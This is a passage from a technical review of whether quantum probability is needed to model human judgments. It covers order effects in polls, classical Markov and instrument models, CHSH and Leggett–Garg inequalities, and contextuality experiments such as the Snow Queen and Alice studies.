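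The notebook in this example is classical, and it alone makes the answers repeat. The repeat-choice model of the Clinton–Gore poll could use the same notebook, with the same result. Models that use instruments also no longer guarantee the equality that made the polls interesting, since Kang notes that models based on general POVMs can violate it. A modeller who wants the equality has to choose instruments that satisfy it. Tull and Ozawa add that classical instruments, which may change the state when someone answers, can produce all these effects too.

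## Can a classical model always reproduce the data?

Arguments for quantum models usually compare them with Bayesian models, in which answering a question doesn't change the person's state. Classical instruments also use only ordinary probability, but they allow answering to change the state. Tull and Ozawa illustrate the difference with a person who has a single bit of memory, set to "yes" or "no". Question A makes the person report the bit without changing it, and question B makes the person report the bit and then reverse it. If the bit starts at "yes", asking A and then B produces two yeses, but asking B and then A produces a yes and then a no. This is the largest possible order effect, and the model producing it is deterministic.

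This kind of disturbance is common outside quantum physics. Checking a tyre's pressure, for instance, lets out a little air. Yet writers in the field often use "classical" to mean "Bayesian". *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* concludes that classical probability allows no order effect, because "yes to Clinton and yes to Gore" is the same set of cases whichever answer comes first. That is true only if asking the first question doesn't change the answer to the second. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* also presents order effects as violations of classical commutativity.

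The classical Markov models in earlier sections could not show interference because people in them pass through the intermediate states with the same probabilities whether or not anyone asks about those states. Tull and Ozawa's Markov models avoid this restriction by having a separate rule for each question, which changes the state only if someone asks that question.

### Three states for the Clinton–Gore poll

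To reproduce the Clinton–Gore poll, it is enough to assume that people remember their last answer. The respondent's state is blank, "yes" or "no", and everyone starts blank. The probability of a yes to each question depends on the state, and the answer then becomes the new state. All the probabilities come straight from the poll:

| State before the question | Yes to Clinton | Yes to Gore |
|---|---|---|
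| Blank | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| "Yes" | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| "No" | 0.11 | 0.38 |

The model's probability of two yeses is $0.53 \times 0.92 \approx 0.49$ when the Clinton question comes first and $0.76 \times 0.74 \approx 0.56$ when the Gore question does. Both match the poll, and so do the other six frequencies, because the model has six adjustable parameters and only six of the poll's frequencies are independent. The model also reproduces the interference effect, since Gore's yes rate is 0.76 when his question comes first but $0.53 \times 0.92 + 0.47 \times 0.38 \approx 0.67$ when it follows the Clinton question.

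The model gives strange predictions for question sequences that weren't in the poll, because its state doesn't record which question an answer belongs to. It treats someone who has just said yes to Clinton the same as someone who has just said yes to Gore. It therefore predicts that about 19 per cent of people would change their answer if asked about Clinton twice in a row, and that about a third would change their answer about Clinton if asked about Gore in between.

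Tull and Ozawa fix this with a nine-state model, which is like the notebook in the previous section without the quantum opinion behind it. Each of the notebook's two lines holds "yes", "no" or nothing, which makes nine combinations. People fill in a blank line with the same probabilities as in the three-state model. Both models reproduce the poll exactly, but in the nine-state model nobody changes an answer.

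Busemeyer and colleagues report that when a question is repeated after a different one, some participants change their answer and others don't. A population in which some people remember all their answers and others remember only their last one would produce the same pattern.

### Any sequence of decisions

The three-state model is a special case of a theorem by Tull and Ozawa, which covers experiments where different groups of people answer different sequences of questions. A classical Markov model reproduces all the results exactly if later questions do not affect earlier answers, a condition Tull and Ozawa call "no-signalling from the future".

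The proof uses a transcript as the state. After $k$ questions, the state is the list $h_k$ of all the questions and answers so far. When the next question comes, the person gives each answer with the probability observed among people with that transcript, which is $P(h_{k+1})/P(h_k)$. The probability of a whole sequence of $n$ answers is then

$$P(h_1)\times\frac{P(h_2)}{P(h_1)}\times\dots\times\frac{P(h_n)}{P(h_{n-1})} = P(h_n),$$

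which is the observed frequency. The condition ensures that $P(h_k)$ has a single value. If the frequency of a first answer depended on what the interviewer was going to ask next, the denominators would be ambiguous.

Every instrument model, classical or quantum, satisfies the same condition, because a later question acts on the state only after the person has given the earlier answers. A classical model can therefore predict any frequencies that a quantum model predicts for a sequence of questions. The reverse also holds, because a classical instrument is a quantum instrument that uses only the diagonal entries of the density operator.

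The Clinton–Gore poll satisfies the condition automatically, since each opening question had only one possible follow-up. The part of the face experiment that Tull and Ozawa analyse also satisfies it. That part compares people who categorised a face before choosing an action with those who only chose an action, and both quantum and classical instruments can reproduce its results for narrow faces. The condition fails if we add the reverse-order trials discussed earlier, where the category question came after the action, and then neither kind of instrument can reproduce the results.

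Tull and Ozawa also consider an example from a textbook by Busemeyer and Peter Bruza that seems harder for classical models. A man and a woman are each choosing one of three cars. The quantum model represents their choices as the same question from two perspectives, related by a reversible rotation of the state. If the man considers only his own preferences, he chooses the Cadillac with probability 0.03. But the probability that he first judges that the woman would choose it and then chooses it himself is 0.34.

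A classical model can do the same with two copies of every mental state. The man starts in the copy for his own perspective. He moves to the corresponding state in the other copy to take the woman's view, and a different rule determines the answer there. He then moves back. Tull and Ozawa prove that this construction reproduces the results of any classical model of the two choices, including one built to match the quantum probabilities.

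### Twelve states with fixed rules

*Modeling combination of question order effect, response replicability effect, and QQ-equality* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2020) gives a model with more psychological content. A person's state consists of an opinion of Clinton, an opinion of Gore, and a personality. There are two possible opinions of each man and three personalities, which makes twelve states.

When asked about either man, people report their opinion of him. Depending on their personality, they then either keep both opinions or change their opinion of the other man. Copiers change it to match the answer they just gave, and contrarians change it to the opposite. These rules involve no randomness, so the probabilities depend only on how many people start in each state.

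A copier who trusts only Gore answers no to both questions if Clinton comes first and yes to both if Gore comes first, which is an order effect. Everyone still gives the same answer when a question is repeated, because copying an opinion back restores the original, and so does reversing it twice. The QQ equality also holds, because the share of people whose two answers match is the same in either order. Copiers' answers always match, contrarians' never do, and everyone else's match if their opinions do.

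Tull and Ozawa put the model's error for the Clinton–Gore poll at 0.75 per cent. An even closer fit needs only six of the twelve states:

| Personality | Trusts | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both opinions | both men | 48.9% |
| Keeps both opinions | neither man | 21.3% |
| Keeps both opinions | only Gore | 17.8% |
| Keeps both opinions | only Clinton | 2.5% |
| Copier | only Gore | 7.5% |
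| Contrarian | both men | 2.0% |

When the Clinton question comes first, for example, the people who say no to both are the 21.3 per cent who trust neither man and the 7.5 per cent who copy. They total 28.8 per cent, compared with 28.9 in the poll. The other frequencies are equally close. The same method works for any pair of tables that satisfies the QQ equality.

Ozawa and Khrennikov's formula for the change of state in this model uses only the diagonal entries of the density operator, so phases never affect the answers. They present the model as quantum, with a twelve-dimensional Hilbert space and quantum instruments, but in a later paper with Tull, Ozawa accepts that we can equally well regard it as classical and deterministic.

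The operators for the two questions commute, which would rule out an order effect in a projective model. Here the order matters because the changes of state don't commute. Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, study "sharp repeatable non-projective measurements" as the class that suits cognition. In such measurements, projectors still represent the answers and immediately repeating a question gives the same answer, but the state does not change by Lüders' rule. The twelve-state instruments belong to this class.

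Ozawa and Khrennikov also claim that the model corrects for the order effect and recovers the "genuine" distribution of opinions. For each man separately, this is the share of people who trusted him when his question came first, 53 per cent for Clinton and 76 per cent for Gore. But the poll does not determine the share who trusted both men at the start. That share can be anything from 30 to 53 per cent, because we can move people from the groups that keep both opinions into suitable groups of copiers or contrarians without changing any frequency in the poll. Choosing one figure requires a further assumption about personalities.

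A longer sequence that repeats the first question would distinguish the twelve-state model from the projective one. For the racial hostility poll, a projective model predicts that at least 11 per cent of people would change their answer when asked the first question again, whereas the twelve-state model predicts that nobody would. Busemeyer and Wang found that some people do change their answers on issues like this, so the twelve-state model would have to include some people who forget or reconsider.

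### What the general construction costs

The three-state model fits the Clinton–Gore poll exactly, but it would also have fitted any other result. It fits the baseball poll, which violates the QQ equality by 0.15. The general construction does the same for longer sequences by using the observed frequencies as its rules for answering. Tull and Ozawa acknowledge that such models may be unsatisfactory as explanations and may have too many parameters.

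Suppose an institute asks each respondent three of ten yes-or-no questions, with a separate group for every possible sequence of three. The transcript model then has 381 states and 3,070 adjustable probabilities, exactly as many as there are independent numbers in the data. It can't predict the answers to a fourth question, or to a new question in the same survey, because it has no entries for them. A quantum model that represents the ten questions as directions in a plane and the respondents as a single arrow has only 19 adjustable numbers. If it fitted all 3,070 numbers in the data, that would be strong evidence that the quantum description captures something about the respondents, but it would probably fail because planar models require reciprocity, which the Clinton–Gore poll already violates.

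General quantum instruments are just as flexible as the transcript model, since they include it as a special case. Too much flexibility can be a problem for other theories as well. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* drops the restriction to Hilbert spaces and models both the Clinton–Gore poll and the baseball poll exactly. Its model can also represent people who repeat their answers only some of the time. But every addition that lets a model fit another kind of result makes a good fit less informative.

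The twelve-state model is testable, even though its eleven adjustable parameters outnumber the response frequencies in the baseball poll. For two questions, it rules out exactly the results that violate the QQ equality, and the poll's results contradict the model because they violate that equality.

### Can data refute classical probability?

Dzhafarov and Kon (2017), in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, argue that no data could contradict classical probability, which they regard as an abstract framework like set theory or logic. We can use it to calculate the chance of rolling an even number from the chances of a die's six faces, but predicting whether the die is fair takes a separate theory about how it was made. They think quantum probability is a separate theory of this kind, which supplies particular numbers for classical probability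 to work with.

On their account, the supposed contradictions arise when people use one name for two different random variables. An answer about Gore given after the Clinton question is a different variable from an answer about Gore given first, just as it might be if the interviewer had used a different tone of voice. They therefore label each variable by its question and context, including the other questions and their order. Nobody in the poll heard both orders, so the variables from the two groups have no joint distribution, and classical probability doesn't require their frequencies to agree. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens applied the same reasoning to revealed and unrevealed outcomes in the disjunction effect.

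Labels handle the face experiment in the same way. "Attacks after categorising the face" and "attacks when only choosing an action" are different variables.

To examine how the labelled variables are related, Dzhafarov and Kon then imagine a joint distribution that covers both orders, called a coupling, and ask how often the two answers to each question can agree. Clinton's rate differs by about 5 points between the orders, so the two answers about him must disagree for at least about 5 per cent of people. For Gore the minimum is between 9 and 10 per cent. If one coupling can reach both minimums, they call the system noncontextual, meaning that the direct influence of one question on the other accounts for all the differences.

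A pair of answers can change from matching to non-matching only if at least one of the answers changes. The share of matching pairs therefore can't differ between the two orders by more than the sum of the two minimums, about 15 points. In the poll it differs by 0.3 points. In the baseball poll it differs by 15 points, which is also within that poll's limit of 24. Dzhafarov and Kon find that question-order data are noncontextual to the extent that the QQ equality holds. They also find no contextuality in the double-slit experiment or its psychological counterparts.

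Dzhafarov and Kon concede that quantum probability is indispensable in physics and has significant achievements in psychology, citing Wang and Busemeyer's work on question order. They also accept that Busemeyer and his colleagues qualify their claims by admitting that classical models of order effects exist, while implying that these models are contrived. Classical probability makes no predictions of its own, so Dzhafarov and Kon can't use it to explain why the QQ equality holds in so many surveys, because the labels permit any relation between the two orders. An explanation has to come from something more specific, such as projective measurement or people who repeat themselves.

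Khrennikov's (2018) reply, *Classical versus quantum probability*, agrees with much of this. He concedes that researchers have often stated the case against classical probability vaguely, and he welcomes the labelling method as a way to demystify quantum probability. But he thinks one version of the claim is defensible. In his view, quantum theory concerns only what we can observe, and the claim's defenders mean that no single classical space built entirely from observable events covers all the contexts. A coupling adds unobservable events, such as what someone who heard the Clinton question first would have said if the Gore question had come first.

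Khrennikov mainly objects that couplings aren't unique. Many of them make the answers agree as often as possible, and nothing determines which is right. He argues that quantum theory has one state and one operator for each question, so he considers it the better tool for psychology.

The uniqueness Khrennikov describes holds only once a modeller has chosen a quantum model. Poll data don't determine the state or the operators, and psychologists also have to choose the number of dimensions. His model with Ozawa has the ambiguity he objects to, because it leaves open whether 30 or 53 per cent of people initially trusted both politicians. His narrower claim about observable events is sound, but it applies equally to a quantum state, which nobody observes directly. The claim is a reason to prefer a theory that doesn't assume answers to questions nobody asked. Instruments also avoid that assumption,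 since the three-state model assigns no opinion to a respondent with a blank memory.

### What "needed" can still mean

Classical models can therefore reproduce the frequencies for decisions made one after another, so the claim that these decisions need quantum probability must mean something else. Tull and Ozawa think that only decisions made in parallel, to which Bell inequalities apply, could support the claim that no classical model can reproduce the data. Their theorem agrees in this respect with Nasu and Maruyama's result for the disjunction effect.

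One could still argue that quantum probability is necessary if we restrict which models count. Most of the literature allows only what Tull and Ozawa call measurement models. In these, the modeller specifies the probability of each answer in each state, and a standard rule then determines how the state changes. In the classical case, the rule is that nothing changes, which gives the Bayesian models. In the quantum case, it is Lüders' rule or its extension to POVMs. The restriction reduces the number of parameters and prevents modellers from designing a change of state to fit each result. With this restriction, quantum models can produce interference and order effects, but classical models can't.

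The quantum models in this class also fail. Khrennikov and colleagues showed that they can't reproduce order effects while also having people repeat their answers. In addition, two quantum questions in a row generally don't form a single measurement of the permitted kind, whereas two Bayesian questions do. General quantum instruments avoid both problems. But a modeller who lets quantum instruments change the state in any way has no obvious reason to deny classical instruments the same freedom, and with that freedom the classical models fit too.

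The remaining claim is that a quantum model needs fewer parameters, or predicts new choices better, than the available classical models. Tull and Ozawa would count it as compelling evidence if a projective model explained a large set of decisions with very few parameters, even though a classical model would also exist. They also say the best explanation may be a new classical theory of measurement, in which asking a question disturbs the person by a fixed, simple rule.

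## What data would rule out every classical model?

Data from a sequence of questions can't rule out every classical model, because in the previous section's transcript model each answer can depend on all earlier questions and answers. Tull and Ozawa therefore turn to decisions that people make in parallel, and they sketch a possible experiment. Participants watch a video, then answer one of four pairs of questions. Each pair combines a question about the sound, either A (was it loud?) or A′ (was it far away?), with one about the picture, either B (was it red?) or B′ (was it natural?).

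In a classical parallel model of this experiment, the mental state has one part for the sound and another for the picture. The two parts can be correlated in any way, since both come from the same video. But the answer about the sound depends only on the sound part and the sound question, and likewise for the picture.

Such a model makes two testable predictions. The first, called no-signalling, is that the share of people who call the sound loud does not depend on which picture question accompanies it. The second is an inequality that limits how strongly the answers can be correlated.

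### The CHSH inequality

John Bell derived the first inequality of this kind in 1964, for pairs of particles that fly apart before two experimenters measure them. In 1969, John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published the version for two questions on each side, now called the CHSH inequality after their initials.

In a classical parallel model, we can assume that each participant has an answer ready for all four questions. If chance plays a part in an answer, we can imagine that the participant rolled the dice for each question in advance. Now arrange the questions in a chain, A–B–A′–B′. If someone's answers to A and B′ differ, at least one pair of neighbours in the chain must differ too. Let $d$ be the share of people whose two answers differ. Then

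$$d(A,B') \le d(A,B) + d(A',B) + d(A',B').$$

It is usual to write this with correlations. The correlation $E$ is the share of matching answers minus the share of differing ones, so $E = 1 - 2d$, and the inequality becomes

$$S = E(A,B) + E(A',B) + E(A',B') - E(A,B') \le 2.$$

The same argument works with the minus sign on any of the other three terms, and swapping "yes" and "no" on one side shows that $S$ can't fall below −2.

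Suppose 15 per cent of participants give differing answers to each of the three neighbouring pairs. Under any classical parallel model, at most 45 per cent can then differ on A and B′. If 85 per cent do, the correlation is 0.7 for each neighbouring pair and −0.7 for A and B′, so $S = 2.8$. No classical parallel model produces these data, whatever the correlation between sound and picture in people's minds.

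The philosopher Arthur Fine proved the converse. His theorem, as stated in *Measuring Bell non-locality in the presence of signaling* (Broom, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), is that a model of this kind exists exactly when the data satisfy both no-signalling and the CHSH inequalities.

### The quantum maximum

A quantum parallel model can reach the figures in the example. Give each part of the mental state a plane, and let the joint state be

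$$\psi = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(a_1\otimes b_1 + a_2\otimes b_2).$$

In this entangled state, two answers match with probability equal to the squared cosine of the angle between their "yes" directions. If the directions for A, B, A′ and B′ lie at 0, 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees in their planes, neighbours in the chain match 85.4 per cent of the time, and A and B′ match 14.6 per cent of the time, which gives $S = 2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$. The answer to each question is "yes" half the time, whichever question is asked with it, so there is no signalling.

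Boris Tsirelson showed that no quantum parallel model can do better. For each question, take the projector for "yes" minus the projector for "no" and call it by the question's letter. Its square is the identity, and the operators for the sound commute with those for the picture. The operator for $S$ is $C = AB + A'B + A'B' - AB'$, and multiplying out its square gives

$$C^2 = 4I + (AA'-A'A)(BB'-B'B).$$

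Each bracket has size at most 2, so $C^2$ is at most 8 and $S$ at most $\sqrt8$. If the two sound questions commute, or the two picture questions do, the product of brackets is zero and the classical limit of 2 returns. A violation therefore needs incompatible questions on both sides, as well as an entangled state. (Tull and Ozawa write the inequality with shares of matching answers, which halves every value. In that form the classical limit is 1 and the quantum limit is $\sqrt2$, so the $2\sqrt2$ they print belongs to the version with correlations.)

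No-signalling alone permits even larger values of $S$. Suppose answers always match for the three neighbouring pairs and never match for A and B′, while each answer on its own is a fair coin toss. Then $S$ is 4, the arithmetic maximum. Physicists call a hypothetical device with these statistics a Popescu–Rohrlich box. *On Contextuality as a Feature of Logic and Probability Theory* (2026) describes it as coordination without communication, since neither side's answers reveal which question the other side received.

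### Four requirements

Tull and Ozawa list what an experiment on people would have to deliver:

- The decision should naturally consist of two parallel decisions.
- The answers should satisfy no-signalling.
- They should violate the CHSH inequality.
- The violation should stay within Tsirelson's bound, so that a quantum model is available.

In their abstract, they urge researchers to "find real world cognitive data violating Bell inequalities". Nobody has yet supplied such data. In the body of the paper, they write that the earlier Bell-type studies of human concepts all violate no-signalling, and they identify that condition as perhaps the main obstacle.

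The argument rests mostly on the first requirement. Tull and Ozawa also prove that any data satisfying no-signalling have a classical model in which the two questions are asked in sequence and their order makes no difference. That model keeps a shared record, so the second answer can depend on the first question. A violation therefore rules out only the classical models that keep the two decisions separate, and experimenters must argue convincingly that people do keep them separate. Tull and Ozawa suggest also asking each pair in sequence, to check that A and B show no order effect. They add that A and A′ should ideally show an order effect, which fits the role of incompatible questions in Tsirelson's proof.

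Data can satisfy Tsirelson's bound and still have no quantum model. Suppose that A and A′ both always match B, and that A′ has correlation 0.8 with B′ and A has correlation zero with it. If each answer on its own is a fair coin toss, there is no signalling, and $S = 2.8$, which is within the bound. But in a quantum model, perfect matching means that the operators for A and B act identically on the state, and so do those for A′ and B. A and A′ would then have the same correlation with B′, contradicting the assumed values.

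### Designs that cannot show a violation

Some experiments can't violate any inequality of this kind, however people answer. If the experimenters ask A with B and A with B′, but never use A′, and A has the same answer frequencies in both pairs, we can always build a joint distribution for the three questions. We draw an answer to A, then draw the answers to B and B′ separately from their observed frequencies given that answer. This reproduces both tables. Dzhafarov and Kon use a system of this shape, two pairs sharing one question, as their example of one that is never contextual.

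We can extend the construction along a chain, so a study that omits one of the four CHSH pairs also always has a classical model. Nikolai Vorob'ev worked out the general rule in 1962. If the sets of questions that people answer together form no cycle, and the tables agree wherever they overlap, a joint distribution always exists. If the sets do form a cycle, some tables that agree on their overlaps have no joint distribution.

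Three questions, asked two at a time, are enough to form a cycle. In *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018) imagine asking each person two of these three questions: do you like chocolate, are you afraid of pain, and do you see your dentist regularly? Suppose that half the answers to each question are "yes", whichever question it is paired with, and that everyone gives opposite answers to their two questions. No assignment of fixed answers to all three questions can produce this pattern, because at least two of any three yes-or-no answers must be the same.

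Three questions cannot show that people need quantum probability if every pair of them is compatible. In a projective model, pairwise compatible questions are all compatible together, so they have a joint distribution and obey the classical limit. The smallest design in which compatible pairs can distinguish quantum from classical models is a cycle of four questions.

### Combinations of concepts

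Diederik Aerts and his colleagues have reported many violations of the CHSH inequality, mostly in the way people combine concepts. In one experiment, participants chose the best example of "two different wind directions". One choice was between north and south or between east and west, and the other was between north-east and south-west or between south-east and north-west. The frequencies that Tull and Ozawa reproduce give correlations of −0.60, −0.60, −0.64 and +0.64, so the size of $S$ is 2.48. (They print a value equivalent to 2.84, which does not follow from their table.) This is between 2 and 2.83, where a quantum parallel model could in principle work.

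However, no parallel model fits these data, because they violate no-signalling. People chose north-east 38 per cent of the time when the other choice was between north and south, but 55 per cent when it was between east and west. *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (Cervantes and Dzhafarov, 2017) reports another experiment, in which participants chose an animal and a sound for the phrase "the animal acts". They preferred the tiger to the cat 86 per cent of the time when the sounds were growling and whinnying, but only 23 per cent when the sounds were snorting and meowing. A cat can meow, so people plainly considered the sounds when they picked the animal.

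Peter Bruza and colleagues studied ambiguous word pairs such as "ring pen", where each word can mean a shape or an object. They primed participants for one sense of each word and recorded whether the interpretation followed the priming. For "ring pen", $S = 2.60$, but one priming of "pen" succeeded 24 per cent of the time with one priming of "ring" and 49 per cent with the other.

Aerts and colleagues reply that equal frequencies are sufficient, but not necessary, to show that there is no signalling. They also propose a different model, in which a single entangled measurement covers both choices and the state need not have two parts. Tull and Ozawa point out that this gives up the argument against classical models. Without separate parts, a classical model can store the observed table for each pair of choices.

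*Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025) gave the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini one of the tests previously used on human participants and reports a violation there too. It also cites 2023 work by Bruza and colleagues in which participants' judgments of faces violated George Boole's "conditions of possible experience", nineteenth-century limits on frequencies that Bell's inequalities restate. Such violations could mean that context causally influences an answer or that the answer is not determinate until someone asks the question, a distinction that *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (2026) describes. When one question can influence the answer to another, a violation does not show which of these happened.

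### Correcting for signalling

Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala developed the Contextuality-by-Default theory to handle data with signalling. It applies the previous section's test for two question orders to four pairs of questions. It treats "A asked with B" and "A asked with B′" as two variables, and the system is noncontextual if one joint distribution lets the two variables for every question agree as often as their frequencies allow. In that case, differences in frequency, which the theory calls direct influences, account for all the dependence on context.

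We can find the corrected limit by lengthening the chain. Each time we pass through a question, we switch from one of its variables to the other, and at best they differ for a share of people equal to the change $\delta$ in the frequency of "yes". The four switches add four terms to the right side of the chain inequality, which becomes

$$S \le 2 + 2(\delta_A + \delta_{A'} + \delta_B + \delta_{B'}).$$

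Kujala and Dzhafarov proved that a system that satisfies every version of this inequality is noncontextual. For the wind directions, the four changes of 9, 2, 17 and 6 points raise the limit to 2.68, above the observed 2.48. For "ring pen" the limit rises to 3.20, well above 2.60.

Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, applied the method to every suitable data set they knew of and found no contextuality. The data included 73 pairs of questions that pollsters or experimenters had asked in both orders, which form the smallest possible cycle. Six pairs were nominally over the limit, five of them by an amount within sampling error. The sixth had a p-value of 0.008, but 73 tests at the 0.01 level have about an even chance of producing at least one false positive. Dzhafarov and colleagues suggested that all context effects in behaviour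 might come from direct influences.

### The Snow Queen and Alice's dinner

Cervantes and Dzhafarov thought there might be another reason for the failures, that the correlations in earlier experiments were too weak to exceed the correction, so they designed an experiment to make $S$ as large as possible. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 1,799 people read a short description of four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story. Gerda and the Snow Queen are beautiful, while the Troll and the Old Finn Woman are unattractive. Gerda and the Old Finn Woman are kind, and the other two are evil. Each respondent then chose one of two characters and one of two characteristics, and the instructions asked for choices that fit the story.

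A respondent who follows the story always matches Gerda with "beautiful" and with "kind", and the Snow Queen with "beautiful" but never with "kind". Following these rules gives $S = 4$. About 8 per cent of respondents chose a wrong combination. Counting only the correct answers, the signalling raised the limit to 3.55, mainly because 84 per cent chose "kind" when the characters were Gerda and the Troll, compared with 37 per cent when they were the other two. $S$ exceeded this limit by 0.45, with a 99.99 per cent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.67. With all answers included, the excess was 0.28.

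Basieva and colleagues followed with six experiments on 6,192 people, who made choices for a fictional Alice. In one, Alice wanted one high-calorie course and one low-calorie course. Participants chose either her starter and main course, her main course and dessert, or her dessert and starter. The survey software rejected any combination that broke her rule, so the correlations had to reach 3. The classical limit for three questions is 1 before correction for signalling. The signalling was mostly in the dessert, where 34 per cent chose the cake when the other choice was the main course and 65 per cent did when it was the starter. The excess over the corrected limit was 1.36. Three similar experiments, on clothes, presents and exercises, gave excesses of 1.44, 1.55 and 1.22.

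The last two experiments had four questions in a cycle. In one, Alice chose directions at two forks on a walk and wanted them to be as similar as possible. In the other, she chose two figures of similar colour. The table compares these with the other four-question experiments. Without signalling, the quantum limit is 2.83.

| Experiment | $S$ | Corrected classical limit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
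| Wind directions | 2.48 | 2.68 | −0.20 |
| "Ring pen" | 2.60 | 3.20 | −0.60 |
| Snow Queen, all answers | 3.35 | 3.07 | +0.28 |
| Snow Queen, correct answers | 4.00 | 3.55 | +0.45 |
| Alice's walk | 4.00 | 3.24 | +0.76 |
| Alice's coloured figures | 4.00 | 4.98 | −0.98 |

Every experiment with a positive excess has a value of $S$ that no quantum parallel model can reach, and the two experiments within the quantum range have no excess. Cervantes and Dzhafarov call their excess of 0.45 moderate compared with 0.83, the most that quantum theory allows above the classical limit. They concede in a footnote that it isn't obvious whether Tsirelson's bound carries over to data with signalling. They also note that if people had split evenly between the two correct answers in the Snow Queen experiment, the result would have been a Popescu–Rohrlich box, which is impossible in both classical and quantum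 physics.

The instructions do not guarantee a positive result, as the coloured figures show. Cervantes and Dzhafarov also simulated respondents who always obey the story but favour one correct answer over the other to a random degree, and about two thirds of the simulated systems were noncontextual. But the degree of contextuality then depends on how evenly people divide between two permitted answers. With Alice's dinner, it would be greatest if every participant chose by tossing a coin.

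### Tests over time

Another kind of test uses a single question at several moments. Some drawings, such as the Necker cube, seem to flip between two orientations while we look at them. Suppose that people always see one orientation or the other, and that reporting it does not affect what they see later. If the orientation at the third of three moments differs from that at the first, it must have flipped between the first and second or between the second and third. Therefore

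$$d(t_1,t_3) \le d(t_1,t_2) + d(t_2,t_3).$$

This temporal Bell inequality, also called a Leggett–Garg inequality, is the chain argument with three links. Harald Atmanspacher and Thomas Filk proposed in 2010 to test it on ambiguous pictures. A quantum model can violate it. If the state rotates by 30 degrees in each interval, the reported orientation changes with probability $\sin^2 30° = 0.25$ after one interval and $\sin^2 60° = 0.75$ after two, where the inequality allows at most 0.50.

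In 2014, James Yearsley and Emmanuel Pothos derived the inequality from two assumptions. Cognitive realism holds that people have a definite state at every moment, and cognitive completeness holds that their behaviour can fully reveal that state. A violation would refute at least one of these, but a classical model can keep the first and drop the second. For example, suppose that each report restarts an internal clock, and the chance of seeing the other orientation is 25 per cent after one interval without a report and 75 per cent after two. This model reproduces the quantum figures without any superposition. Since the reports come in sequence, the theorem on sequential data guarantees that some such model exists.

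Masanari Asano and colleagues ran a related test with Schröder's staircase, a drawing of stairs that people can see from above or below. Three groups of about 50 people saw it at eleven angles, in ascending, descending or random order. The researchers compared answers at three of the angles, using a different pair from each group. Dzhafarov and colleagues found that the result was 1.23 below the corrected limit, so the order of presentation shifted people's answers more than enough to account for the correlations.

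### Influence inside one head

The positive results for the Snow Queen and for Alice establish contextuality in Dzhafarov and Kujala's sense, but they do not rule out an ordinary influence of one question on the answer to another. Basieva and colleagues themselves give a classical model in which each person starts with one of eight combinations of inclinations, such as soup, beans and cake. If the two relevant inclinations fit Alice's rule, the person follows them. Otherwise, the person picks one of the permitted combinations at random. With seven free parameters, the model exactly reproduces the results of the four experiments with three questions. They also stress that contextuality analysis isn't a theory of how people choose and that ordinary psychological models can produce both contextual and noncontextual results.

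The correction can miss an influence, because an influence need not change the frequency of any single answer. Suppose a participant sees both questions, tosses a coin for the first answer, and repeats that answer for the second, except for the pair A and B′, where the participant gives the opposite answer. The frequencies are 50 per cent throughout, so the correction is zero and $S$ is 4. Yet the second answer depends entirely on the first and on which pair the participant received. Cervantes and Dzhafarov accept that their "direct influence" is a mathematical term, defined by changes in frequency, and that hidden influences are possible. They regard such cases as artificial and appeal to Einstein's remark that the Lord is subtle but not malicious. That principle is reasonable for particles, but in these experiments the respondents see both choices on one screen and are instructed to make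 the second fit the first.

Broom and colleagues measure the same data differently. They calculate the largest fraction of trials that a model without any influence between the sides could explain. For data without signalling, this fraction is $(4-S)/2$ when $S$ is above 2, which is 59 per cent at the quantum maximum. With signalling, the fraction is the smallest of 128 sums of observed frequencies, and $(4-S)/2$ is still an upper limit. For the wind directions, the fraction is at most 76 per cent, although Contextuality-by-Default classes those data as noncontextual. For the correct answers to the Snow Queen questions, it is zero. Both methods correct for signalling but use different definitions of influence, and Broom and colleagues say this is why the conclusions differ markedly. Their measure doesn't identify the influence, which may be as simple as reading the other question.

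Physicists have a better reason to dismiss influences between the two measurements, because they can place them so far apart that no signal slower than light could connect them. Some still dispute what a violation shows. *On the applicability of Kolmogorov's theory of probability* (2026) describes models in which the detectors behave randomly, in a way that depends on the chosen settings, and finds that these models can violate the inequality as strongly as possible.

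Nothing comparable separates two decisions made by one person. In their reply to Khrennikov, Dzhafarov and Kon say that the influence of one task on the answer to another is as basic to behaviour as its randomness, and that better experiments won't remove it as they often do in physics. If they are right, experimenters will rarely meet the no-signalling requirement. Testing two people in separate rooms would remove the influence, but there would then be no reason to expect a violation, since quantum models of decision make no claim about the physics of brains. Tull and Ozawa therefore consider a single person with two mental spaces. They cite 2025 work by Khrennikov and Makiko Yamada on how violations could arise from classical neurons. If a classical network can produce violations, they rule out only classical models that keep the two decisions separate, not classical models like the network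 itself.

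## Do quantum models predict choices or only fit them?

Since classical models can reproduce the same data, quantum models have to justify themselves by predicting something. Yukalov and Sornette doubt that most of them do. When modellers fit interference to the very result that suggested it, they object, the model covers only the case at hand, and the observations behind it can't also test it. They set three requirements for a real explanation:

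- A general theory should cover any cognitive phenomenon, so that nobody has to invent a model for each experiment.
- The theory should state when interference appears and when it cannot.
- It should make numerical predictions without fitted parameters, about situations that did not motivate it.

They regard fitting as only a trivial first step in testing a model.

The first requirement is too strong if it rules out separate models for separate tasks. Quantum physics has general rules, but physicists still need a different model for each atom. The important test is whether a number estimated in one experiment restricts what can happen in another. Their own theory doesn't fully meet the third requirement, because the quarter law gives only the size of the attraction factor and misses the measured averages.

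### One phase for one probability

Suppose an experiment gives the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the two paths to an answer, and the probability $P$ of that answer when nobody asks the intermediate question. Rearranging the two-path formula gives

$$\cos\theta = \frac{P - p_1 - p_2}{2\sqrt{p_1p_2}}.$$

By adjusting the phase $\theta$, the model can fit any choice probability $P$ between $(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2$ and $(\sqrt{p_1}+\sqrt{p_2})^2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two paths. If both are 0.25, this range runs from 0 to 1, so the model fits every possible result.

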